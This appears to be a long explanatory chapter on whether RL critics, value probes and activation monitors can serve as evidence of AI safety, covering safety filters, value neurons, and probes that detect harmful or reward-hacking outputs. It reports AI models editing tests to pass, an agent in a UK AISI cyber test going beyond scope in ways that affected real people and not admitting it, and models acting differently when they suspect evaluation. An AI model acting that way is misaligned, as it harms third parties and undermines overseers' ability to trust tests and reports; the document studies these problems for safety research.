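Distances and prices are easy to compute. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that for many kinds of agent, no simulator supplies reliable safety labels.

### Testing the critic with the filter switched on

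A filter changes which states the agent visits and what happens after each proposed step. Suppose a safety critic gives the exact probability that the coin-tosser in the corridor ends in the pit: 3/4 from cell 2, 1/2 from cell 3 and 1/4 from cell 4. The filter blocks any step with a risk above 0.6 and sends the agent right instead, so it blocks the step from cell 3 to cell 2. The agent now always reaches the exit, and its true risk on the level floor is zero. The critic's estimate of 1/2 for cell 3 is now wrong because it describes the coin-tosser without the filter.

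If the critic learns from the filtered agent instead, it learns that stepping from cell 3 to cell 2 is harmless, because the filter will block the next step onto the slope. The new filter blocks only that last step, so it interferes less and is just as safe. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on the filtered policy specifically to avoid needless pessimism, and Thananjeyan and colleagues also train theirs on the filtered policy.

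A working filter creates another problem by keeping examples of danger out of the new data. The filtered agent never steps from cell 2 onto the slope. As the network trains on other steps, its risk estimate for that step may drift below 0.6, and the filter would then allow it. Thananjeyan and colleagues keep the recorded violations in the critic's training data, which should help prevent this drift.

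The task policy also adapts to the filter. When the filter replaces a proposed action, their method records the result under the action the policy proposed. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded in the block task, because the policy couldn't learn what its proposals led to. But with relabelling, proposing left or right from cell 2 has the same result, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer right. A policy trained behind a filter may therefore be dangerous without one. Training can also favour any dangerous but rewarding action that the critic wrongly allows, as happens when a policy exploits a critic used as its reward.

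A test of the critic on unfiltered runs is weak evidence about the combined system. Mootz and colleagues used calibration data from random pushes, but in use a planner proposes the actions and braking changes where the ball goes next. Their 2 percent limit doesn't cover runs under those conditions, and they leave extending it to future work. An engineer can recalibrate the threshold on proposals made while the filter is running, but the new threshold again changes which states the system visits. The final test therefore needs fresh runs with the policy, critic, threshold and fallback all fixed. Failures are easy to count in such a test, but false alarms are not, because a blocked action never happens. To find out whether it would have caused harm, the engineer needs a simulator or a copy of the system in which the action can go ahead.

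## What do value estimates inside trained models look like?

A language model trained without a critic may still carry an estimate of its own chances of success in its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Anyone who could read that estimate would have a value function for the model. Researchers have searched language models for such estimates, and have also examined the critics of game-playing agents to find out what their value estimates depend on.

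### Reading activations and changing them

The first method is to train a value probe. A researcher records a network's activations in many situations, notes the outcome of each run, and fits a small model to predict that outcome from the activations. The simplest probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. If a probe predicts well on new runs, the activations contain information about the outcome.

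A network's activations may contain information about value even if the network never computes a value. Suppose the network of the corridor agent that always goes right has one unit per cell, set to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. A linear probe with weights of 0.81, 0.90 and 1 on the units for cells 2, 3 and 4 outputs the optimal values exactly. With weights of 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, the probe uses the same activations to output the values for a different agent, the coin-tosser. The network represents only the agent's position, and the values come from the probe's training data.

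The second method is to change the input or the network's activations and observe the effect. If a researcher alters one detail of the input and the critic's estimate moves, the estimate depends on that detail. A researcher can also silence an activation by setting it to zero, or steer the network by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. If silencing an activation changes the behaviour, later computation relied on it. But many kinds of damage make a network perform worse, so a drop in performance doesn't reveal what the silenced activation represented. Zero can also be far from an activation's usual value, so silencing an activation that is usually 50 is a much larger change than silencing one that is usually 0.1.

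Explaining a value estimate is also different from explaining what the agent does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) examined a popular technique that divides a prediction among the input features. Applied to a critic, it shows how much each feature contributes to the predicted return, but not how the feature affects the agent's behaviour or performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore treats predictions and outcomes as separate things to explain.

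### What a game agent's critic responds to

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton and colleagues, was an early study of what a critic learns. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game where the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They traced which parts of the screen raised or lowered the value estimate and found that the network responded to recognisable objects, including coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they edited the network to ignore one kind of hazard, the agent failed more often because of that hazard.

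In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The probes could read many concepts that human players use, and the researchers tracked how these became readable over training. The piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluations also moved towards the conventional ones. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a simpler analysis of foraging agents, in which satiety and the time until the next meal both helped to predict the critics' estimates.

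In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or mining a diamond. It also gets 0.1 for each point of health it gains and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. They then took thousands of recorded states, changed one or two details in each, and checked whether the critic ranked the versions as the rules of the game would suggest.

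| Detail changed | Expected ranking | Share of cases in which the critic agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in view; iron pickaxe, needed to mine it | Highest value with both | 95.6% |
| Iron in view; stone pickaxe, needed to mine it | Highest value with both | 87.7% |
| Plant ripe or unripe | Higher value if ripe | 99.3% |
| Water in view, at different levels of thirst and health | Water adds most value when both levels are low | 82.3% |
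| Cow in view, at different levels of hunger and health | Cow adds most value when both levels are low | 83.2% |
| Inventories from early and late in a game swapped | Lower value with the late inventory, at both stages | 89.1% |

A critic that ranked states at random would agree in half of the plant cases and in about a quarter of the others. The diamond test rules out the simplest alternative, that the critic raises its estimate whenever it sees a diamond. The tests support the claim that the critic responds to combinations of features that predict reward. Naderi and colleagues go further and conclude that it contains an implicit model of its world, but it might respond this way without being able to predict what the next state will look like. For the diamond, iron and plant tests, the researchers chose states immediately before a successful collection, so these results give little evidence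 of how the critic judges unfamiliar or distant opportunities.

In the episode that the researchers plot, the critic's value estimate starts high and falls almost to zero as the agent succeeds, because fewer achievements remain to be rewarded. The swapped inventories explain this pattern. The agent has no memory, so the critic seems to estimate progress from what the agent is carrying. An alarm triggered by drops in this critic's value would go off each time the agent did well.

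In 69 percent of 10,000 test episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. This follows from the reward. Losing a point of health reduces the reward by 0.1, and regaining it 20 steps later adds only 0.082 after discounting at γ = 0.99. Once few achievements remain, staying alive can therefore have a negative value, while entering lava ends the episode without a penalty. The critic's estimate was negative in 72 percent of the states just before the agent entered lava, and in 99 percent of them food, water or energy was nearly exhausted. As in the corridor, a value of zero would not distinguish an agent about to die from one that lives on without gaining or losing any reward.

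When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and completed the two hardest achievements more often. They trained only one agent with each reward, so another training run might produce a critic that uses different shortcuts.

### Value neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched for a value function inside language models. At each token, their probe, a small two-layer network, reads the hidden state of one of the model's layers, a list of several thousand activations, and estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. They trained the probe by TD learning, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

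They then looked for the activations that the probe relied on. Each position in the hidden state, which they call a neuron, is connected to the probe by a set of weights. They removed the neurons with the smallest total weight first and measured how well the remaining ones separated questions the model would answer correctly from the rest. Accuracy hardly changed even with only 1 percent of the neurons left, which is about 36 of 3,584 in a model with 7 billion parameters. They call these remaining neurons value neurons. A small set is therefore enough to make the prediction, but other sets may contain the same information.

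To test whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues silenced them while a 7-billion-parameter model solved MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The undamaged model solves 75.2 percent. They silenced 1 percent of the neurons in one layer at a time and compared several ways of choosing them:

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by a next-token probe | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
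|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The next-token probe has the same design as the value probe but predicts the next word instead of success. Wanda finds important parts of a network from the size of its weights and activations. Removing the neurons chosen by either method did far less damage than removing the value neurons, so the value neurons are clearly important to the model's performance.

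They may matter for some reason other than estimating value. After the change to layer 5, the model failed nearly every problem. Losing an estimate of success should not by itself cause that, because an agent trained with a separate critic can run without the critic.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy from 93.0 to 52.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2 to 66.2 percent on the science questions of ARC. Accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on another. These results fit the idea that the neurons serve reasoning, but answer length could produce a similar pattern. If the damage had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal error at each token, it would ruin 63 percent of 1,000-token answers and only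 1 percent of 10-token answers. Testing long answers that require little reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

The paper calls its intervention results preliminary and names two possible confounds. The value neurons may overlap with positions that have unusually large activations, and setting those to zero is a drastic change. In layer 2, the researchers silenced four kinds of component already known for extreme values or outsized influence, and accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 65.8 and 76.0 percent. This makes the explanation less likely for layer 2, but the researchers did not run this test on layer 5, where the damage was greatest.

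The other confound is that the selected neurons may change when a new probe learns from different answers. Xu and colleagues compared probes for a base model and for two models that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The base model shared about 44 percent of its top 1 percent of neurons with each descendant. That is far more than the 1 percent expected by chance, but more than half differed. The overlap suggests that some information about success was present before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not give its results.

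### Signals that resemble prediction errors

A second set of neurons in the same study tracks changes in value. Xu and colleagues estimated the model's chance of success after each paragraph by sampling continuations, and trained another probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next. They called the neurons this probe relied on "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. In the examples they show, one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake.

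The individual examples show a clearer pattern than the averages do. For one model, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured changes was 0.28, averaged over all layers. That was for paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, and with a threshold of 10 points the correlation was 0.15. A monitor would have to judge every paragraph, including the many that change little.

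The probe was still useful for choosing between continuations. For each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the probe picked one. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 percent across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for picking at random and 67.3 percent when the model itself judged the candidates. This test used the probe's best layer.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found similar signals in Llama 3 70B. They had the model play simple text games and told it its rewards as it played. In one game, it chose left or right twice and then received a reward. A Q-learning algorithm fitted Llama's choices over 30 rounds better than an algorithm that considered only immediate rewards.

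They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation pattern from a few features, which are often easier to interpret than single activations. In this game, the feature that best matched the algorithm's TD error had a correlation of 0.58 with it, which accounts for about a third of the variation. When the researchers silenced this feature, Llama scored lower and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Silencing the feature with the lowest correlation did not have this effect, but that is a weak comparison because a feature can have a low correlation just by being inactive most of the time.

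Llama was trained only to predict text, so any reward these signals track comes from the game in the prompt, and they may not track reward at all. In a third experiment, the prompt was a random walk through a network of linked words, with no rewards. The researchers again found features that matched TD errors, which in this case measured surprise about which words would follow. A feature that looks like a reward prediction error may therefore be part of a more general mechanism for learning from surprises.

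*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* gives evidence that training can draw on a model's existing estimate of how well things are going. The researchers trained language models in a maze and extracted one activation pattern for rewarded runs and another for punished runs. The two patterns pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made the models express uncertainty, refuse requests and backtrack excessively. The models may not use the pattern in the same way without this intervention.

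### Is the probe just recognising hard questions?

A value probe can score well without tracking what the model writes, as can a critic for text. If a model solves half of its prompts 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time, a probe can reach an AUC of 0.95 just by recognising which half a prompt belongs to.

Before the model has written anything, its value depends only on the question and the model's own ability, so value neurons are right to reflect difficulty at that point. But most of their accuracy figures were measured there, so they cannot show whether the neurons follow an attempt as it unfolds. Value neurons are also only a little more accurate than question length, the simplest measure of difficulty. Across four models and two sets of questions, the average AUC was 0.67 for value neurons and 0.62 for question length. On the smallest model, length did better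 on both sets.

Kirin (2026) tested this confound in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, answered artificial logic questions while a probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens. Kirin used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. On the first set of questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a measure of how confidently the model had chosen its words.

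On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the comparison, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it required. This raised the comparison's AUC to 0.681, nearly the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain that might be due to chance.

The probe carried some information beyond difficulty. Kirin compared correct and wrong answers to the same question, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier that counted words in the question and the same 48 tokens reached 75 percent. In a larger sample, the probe picked correctly 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, and 52 percent of the time otherwise. It seems to have mainly detected that the model was reaching a conclusion early, which was also visible in the text. On school mathematics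 problems, it picked the correct answer in 53 percent of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

### Finding the step where an attempt is lost

In the corridor, a step onto the slope makes failure certain before it happens. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for similar steps in mathematics answers. They took wrong answers from two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) and sampled continuations from many points in each. Some answers had almost no chance of success from the start, and others could still have succeeded at every point checked. In a third group, the chance of success fell at one step, and no more than 10 percent of the continuations from any later point succeeded.

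A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct had an AUC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77 for the two models. The probe was least useful for wrong answers with a single fatal step, where a warning would matter most. For the larger model, it gave 81 percent of these answers at least a 50 percent chance of being correct, even when applied to the full answer, compared with 47 percent of wrong answers that had remained recoverable throughout.

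A second probe, trained on the success rates of the sampled continuations instead of the final result alone, read the same hidden states and ranked these two groups in the opposite order. Given a random answer with a fatal step and a random recoverable one, the first probe scored the one with the fatal step higher 76 percent of the time, and the second probe did so 40 percent of the time. As with the two sets of weights in the corridor, the ranking depended on how the researchers trained the probe. The two probes also differed in other parts of their design, so the training labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

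None of the individual probes located the fatal step better than a rule that ignored the content and guessed a point about three quarters of the way through. For the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues trained probes specifically for this task, but these didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five of them beat the rule under one of two training settings. They also trained a probe to estimate the chance of success at each step, and its average error was larger than that of a constant guess of zero.

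These results don't prove that the information is absent. The researchers identified the fatal steps using only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so some of the labels are probably wrong. They also read some hidden states slightly too early, before the end of the step. In practice, sampling continuations is still the more dependable way to find where an attempt went wrong, as it is with PPO critics for text.

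### Probes trained on harm and cheating

The value probes described so far predict correctness, but a correct answer can still be harmful. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to reasoning models and trained a linear probe to predict from the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. On one model and benchmark, the probe had an F1 score of 69, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the best text-based method scored 52. After 20 sentences, the probe could make useful predictions about responses that came up to 50 sentences later. On two other models, the probe still had the best F1 score, but a text classifier did as well or better on a measure that covers all classification thresholds.

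These probes have their own version of the difficulty confound, because a model nearly always refuses some requests and nearly always answers others. *SafeSwitch* (2025) predicted unsafe responses with F1 scores above 85 percent before the model began writing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a probe predicted refusal only weakly through most of the request but much better near its end, before any visible reasoning. A probe can therefore score well by detecting which requests the model tends to answer. To show that a probe tracks the reasoning, researchers would have to compare its scores on safe and unsafe responses to the same request.

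Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained probes to tell which version had produced the activations. In models trained on mixtures of the two datasets, the probes' scores generally rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, and their verdicts mostly agreed with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. But the probes' labels were based on each model's training, so a probe could succeed by recognising traces of that training even in an answer where the model did nothing wrong.

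In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual attempts instead. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems, sometimes by changing the tests or writing the expected outputs into the program. One set of labels marked every attempt to cheat, and the other marked only cheating that worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

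On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful cheating detected it with AUCs between 0.88 and 0.99. For all cheating attempts, including failed ones, their AUCs were only 0.13 to 0.65. Some monitors tended to score cheating attempts lower than honest work, because failed attempts were negative examples in their training data. Training on all attempts raised the range to 0.96 to 0.998. These figures compare runs on the same problem, so the monitors could not succeed by detecting which problems were easy to cheat on.

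A value probe trained to predict whether the visible tests pass would have a similar blind spot. It would give a low value to both failed cheating and honest mistakes, and a high value to successful cheating.

In 98 percent of the cheating attempts on these problems, the model had changed the tests, so the monitors had mainly learned to detect test editing, which comparing the files would also show. But a monitor that reads activations can respond while the model is still writing. Jiang and colleagues also used their detector as a penalty during reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent, and the detector stayed accurate as the policy changed.

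## What does even an accurate value estimate leave out?

A critic could be free of every error described so far and still be a poor guide to safety. To get from "the estimate is high" to "the agent will stay safe", an evaluator has to assume that the reward registers every harm that matters, that the policy stays the same, that deployment resembles training, and that the agent's choices depend on the estimate. Any of these assumptions can fail while the critic is exact. (Even if they all hold, discounting and averaging can still hide a late or rare disaster.)

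### Harm that costs no reward

If a power cable for someone else's machine lay across cell 4 of the corridor and the agent cut it on the way to the exit, the agent would still receive only the reward of 1 for entering the exit. Cell 3 would therefore still be worth 0.9. A detour around the cable that took two more moves would be worth only 0.73, so an exact critic would assign a higher value to cutting the cable than to going around it.

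How much a high value reveals about harm depends on the price that the reward puts on harm. Let the agent earn at most 1 per step, and let each harmful event cost it p. If D is the expected number of harmful events, discounted in the same way as rewards, then V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − pD, which gives

D ≤ (1/(1 − γ) − V)/p.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the highest possible value is 100. Suppose an agent's value V is 99. If each harmful event carries a penalty p of 10, the expected discounted number of harmful events, D, is at most 0.1. If p is only 0.1, D can be as high as 10, which allows an average of one harmful event every ten steps. If harm carries no penalty, V sets no limit on D.

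Designers can only penalise harms they have thought of. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* warns that an agent optimising a learned stand-in for the true reward might overlook side effects or seek power. Agents that use computers have especially many possible side effects. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

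An exact value function for "flag retrieved" would measure only how likely the model was to retrieve the flag. If breaking into an outsider's computer made success more likely, the value would go up. AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked.

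### One policy and one set of tools

V^π describes only the policy π, and further training changes the policy. An agent that never fails is worth 100 under the safe-step reward at γ = 0.99. If retraining leaves its action unchanged on 99 percent of steps, but every changed action is fatal, the new policy is worth 49.75, while the old critic still outputs 100.

The old Q-values do not solve this problem, because they account for only one changed action. For the agent that always goes right, stepping left from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.73. The loss is small because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent turns round immediately afterwards. But an agent retrained to go left every time ends up in the pit.

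A new tool can make the values obsolete even if the policy doesn't change. For example, a coding agent might learn to manage records in a practice database before its owner connects the same commands to the real one. The agent still maps the same text to the same commands, but the dynamics have changed, and a careless deletion now destroys customers' records. If a tool adds new actions instead, a policy that never uses them keeps its old value, but developers add tools because they want the agent to use them.

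A developer can refit the critic after every change, or estimate new Monte Carlo values if they can restart the agent safely. Both methods work only for changes the developer knows about, and the developer may not hear when a website the agent uses adds a payment button.

### The coin and the wall

Differences between training and deployment can also leave an agent as skilled as before but change what its skill achieves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, the platform game from the study of critics described earlier. They trained an agent with PPO on levels where the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

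In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new environment continues to act capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal. To distinguish this from incompetence, researchers tested whether the agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

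The CoinRun critic made the same kind of mistake. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This isn't a fault on the training levels, where the coin and the wall always appeared together and a critic could predict reward perfectly from either one. Once the coin has moved, the critic still gives its highest value to the end of the level, where there is nothing to collect.

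More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the test levels without reward information also generalised correctly. But Langosco and colleagues trained a maze-running agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

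The designer also has to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so even exact values for the training mazes could not have predicted this choice.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a more capable agent may pick up on cues that distinguish training or testing from real use. In the corridor, the cue could be a lamp that is lit throughout training and dark afterwards. If an agent goes right when the lamp is lit and left when it is dark, its value in cell 3 is 0.9 during training and 0 afterwards. No step in training leads from a lit state to a dark one, so the Bellman equation doesn't connect the two values. If the critic's input includes the lamp, its estimates for the dark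 corridor are guesses. Otherwise, it outputs 0.9 for cell 3 whether the lamp is lit or dark.

Frontier language models now often consider that they may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which looks inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test and that this affects a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

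Models may suspect a test most often where an evaluator most needs a clean result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that suspicion averaged about 29 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview, with peaks in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. An evaluator can't solve this by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention a test when it was aware of one.

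A model might misbehave on 10 percent of runs when it suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of test runs, it would misbehave on only 0.4 percent of them. It could then misbehave 25 times as often in real use, and a critic fitted to the test runs would be accurate for test conditions but not for real use.

It is less clear whether real models behave like this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For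 the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's true objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false objective lowered it. An evaluator therefore can't correct test results by assuming that models always behave better in tests than in real use. Cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

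Records from real use would supply some of the missing data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But someone has to label which runs ended badly before a critic can be fitted to these records, and a completed task may not show how the agent completed it.

### What the actor keeps

Even with a suitable reward, a fixed policy and familiar conditions, the critic's estimate may not affect the agent's decisions. Developers usually discard the critic after training, and the trained actor may represent its surroundings quite differently than the critic did.

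*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an assembly line. The agent must accept good parts and reject defective ones, and the run ends early if it accepts a defective part. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct decision, with no discounting. Under a perfect policy, a state with three parts left is worth 3, whether the next part is good or defective. The critic can compute this value from just the number of parts left, without the one fact the actor needs, which is whether the next part is good. An evaluator who sees a value of 3 therefore can't tell whether the agent is about to accept or reject the part.

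They add that an actor limited to the critic's ideal representation would do best to reject everything. That isn't always true, since accepting everything would be better on a short line with few defects. In either case, the actor cannot tell good parts from bad ones, so it cannot follow the best policy.

To see whether trained networks divide the work like this, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Some agents had one internal representation for both actor and critic, and others had two separate ones. For PPO, the separate representations differed from the shared one as follows:

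| Information in the representation | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The critic became better at tracking how the game unfolds, and the actor became better at identifying actions. The critic also held more information about the particular training level, as expected, since future reward depends on everything left in that level. But a critic that recognises training levels may have little to base its estimates on in a new one.

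Value information in the actor rises even though the actor is not trained to predict values. Garcin and colleagues attribute this rise to the data. The critic influences training so that the policy reaches situations containing more information about value, while the share of this information that the actor extracts hardly changes. A value probe fitted to such an actor might therefore predict value well even though the actor does not choose actions by their value.

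To test whether their CoinRun agent behaved as its critic's values would suggest, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking high values would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through every time, continuing right. The actor had learned to move right, even though its critic had learned to value the wall.

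Training gave the actor no reason to learn anything else, because every run that reached the wall also reached the coin and ended. The actor therefore never had to choose between staying and moving on. Langosco and colleagues note that this kind of mismatch could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function.

### Is reward what the agent wants?

This agent received reward only for coins and ended up running right. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that training makes an agent pursue reward. The argument rests on how policy-gradient methods such as PPO use it. In the simplest version, after the agent takes action a in state s, the change to the network's weights is proportional to

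(G − V(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, and the second factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. Reward enters only as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and that computation may concern coins, walls or moving right without representing reward at all.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner strongly disagrees with the common expectation that very capable trained policies will be reward optimizers. On this view, agents can still exploit flawed rewards. For example, a coding model that writes the expected test outputs into its program may just have learned a trick that training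 reinforced. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment.

Critics reply that this restriction weakens the claim too much because it excludes systems such as AlphaZero that choose their moves by search. They also argue that the training method doesn't determine what the network learns. A policy trained with PPO could learn to plan internally, and that planning could be directed at getting reward. Others find the yes-or-no question unhelpful because the answer depends on the agent and how it learned.

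Recent language models give the critics some support. Hobbhahn describes models that reason about what the grader will reward and look for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a stated objective changes behaviour is also consistent with a model trying to work out what will score well. But a model whose only goal is to do the task properly would also benefit from knowing what the task is for, and searching for the grader could be another reinforced habit. Turner's definition suggests a clearer test, in which the model can either complete the task or collect the reward, but not both.

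Even an exact value estimate can't establish why an agent acts as it does. An agent that wants coins, one that runs to the right out of habit, and one that seeks reward for its own sake all have the same value function on levels where they act alike.

### Agents that plan with their value function

A value function is much better evidence of an agent's aims when the agent consults it each time it acts. A simple planner in the corridor might look one step ahead and move to the neighbouring cell with the higher discounted estimate. If its critic wrongly gives the slope a value of 5, the planner in cell 2 compares 4.5 for going left with 0.81 for going right and steps onto the slope. For such an agent, the critic's mistaken estimate predicts behaviour better than the slope's true value of 0 would.

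Game programs that use tree search work partly like the one-step planner, but their value estimates determine moves less directly because a deep search can override them. The near-certainty of KataGo's value head still helps explain why the program left doomed stones undefended.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a similar case for brains and for future systems built on the same principles. In his account, inborn circuits supply the reward, and a learned value function scores each plan as it comes to mind. Plans with high scores persist and lead to action. A person's wants therefore depend on the learned function and may differ from what the inborn circuits reward. Someone who has never tried an addictive drug may not want it, even though taking it would produce a strong reward signal.

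In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle about reinforcement learning as a model of natural agents. The model seems to require reward to be simple enough for an innate signal that drives learning, yet also to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. If a learned value function guides choice, reward only has to be the innate signal that drives learning.

Knowing what a planner pursues doesn't show whether that thing is its goal or a means to its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In the training mazes, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. High values for states with keys in the training mazes would have been equally consistent with a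 goal of collecting keys and a goal of opening chests.

An evaluator also has to confirm that the agent uses the estimate, by changing it and watching the behaviour. Lowering the value of the slope to zero makes the one-step planner turn right. But editing the critic of a trained PPO agent doesn't change its behaviour if the actor runs without the critic. Language models have no such obvious place to intervene, and silencing their value neurons did not settle whether they use the estimate.
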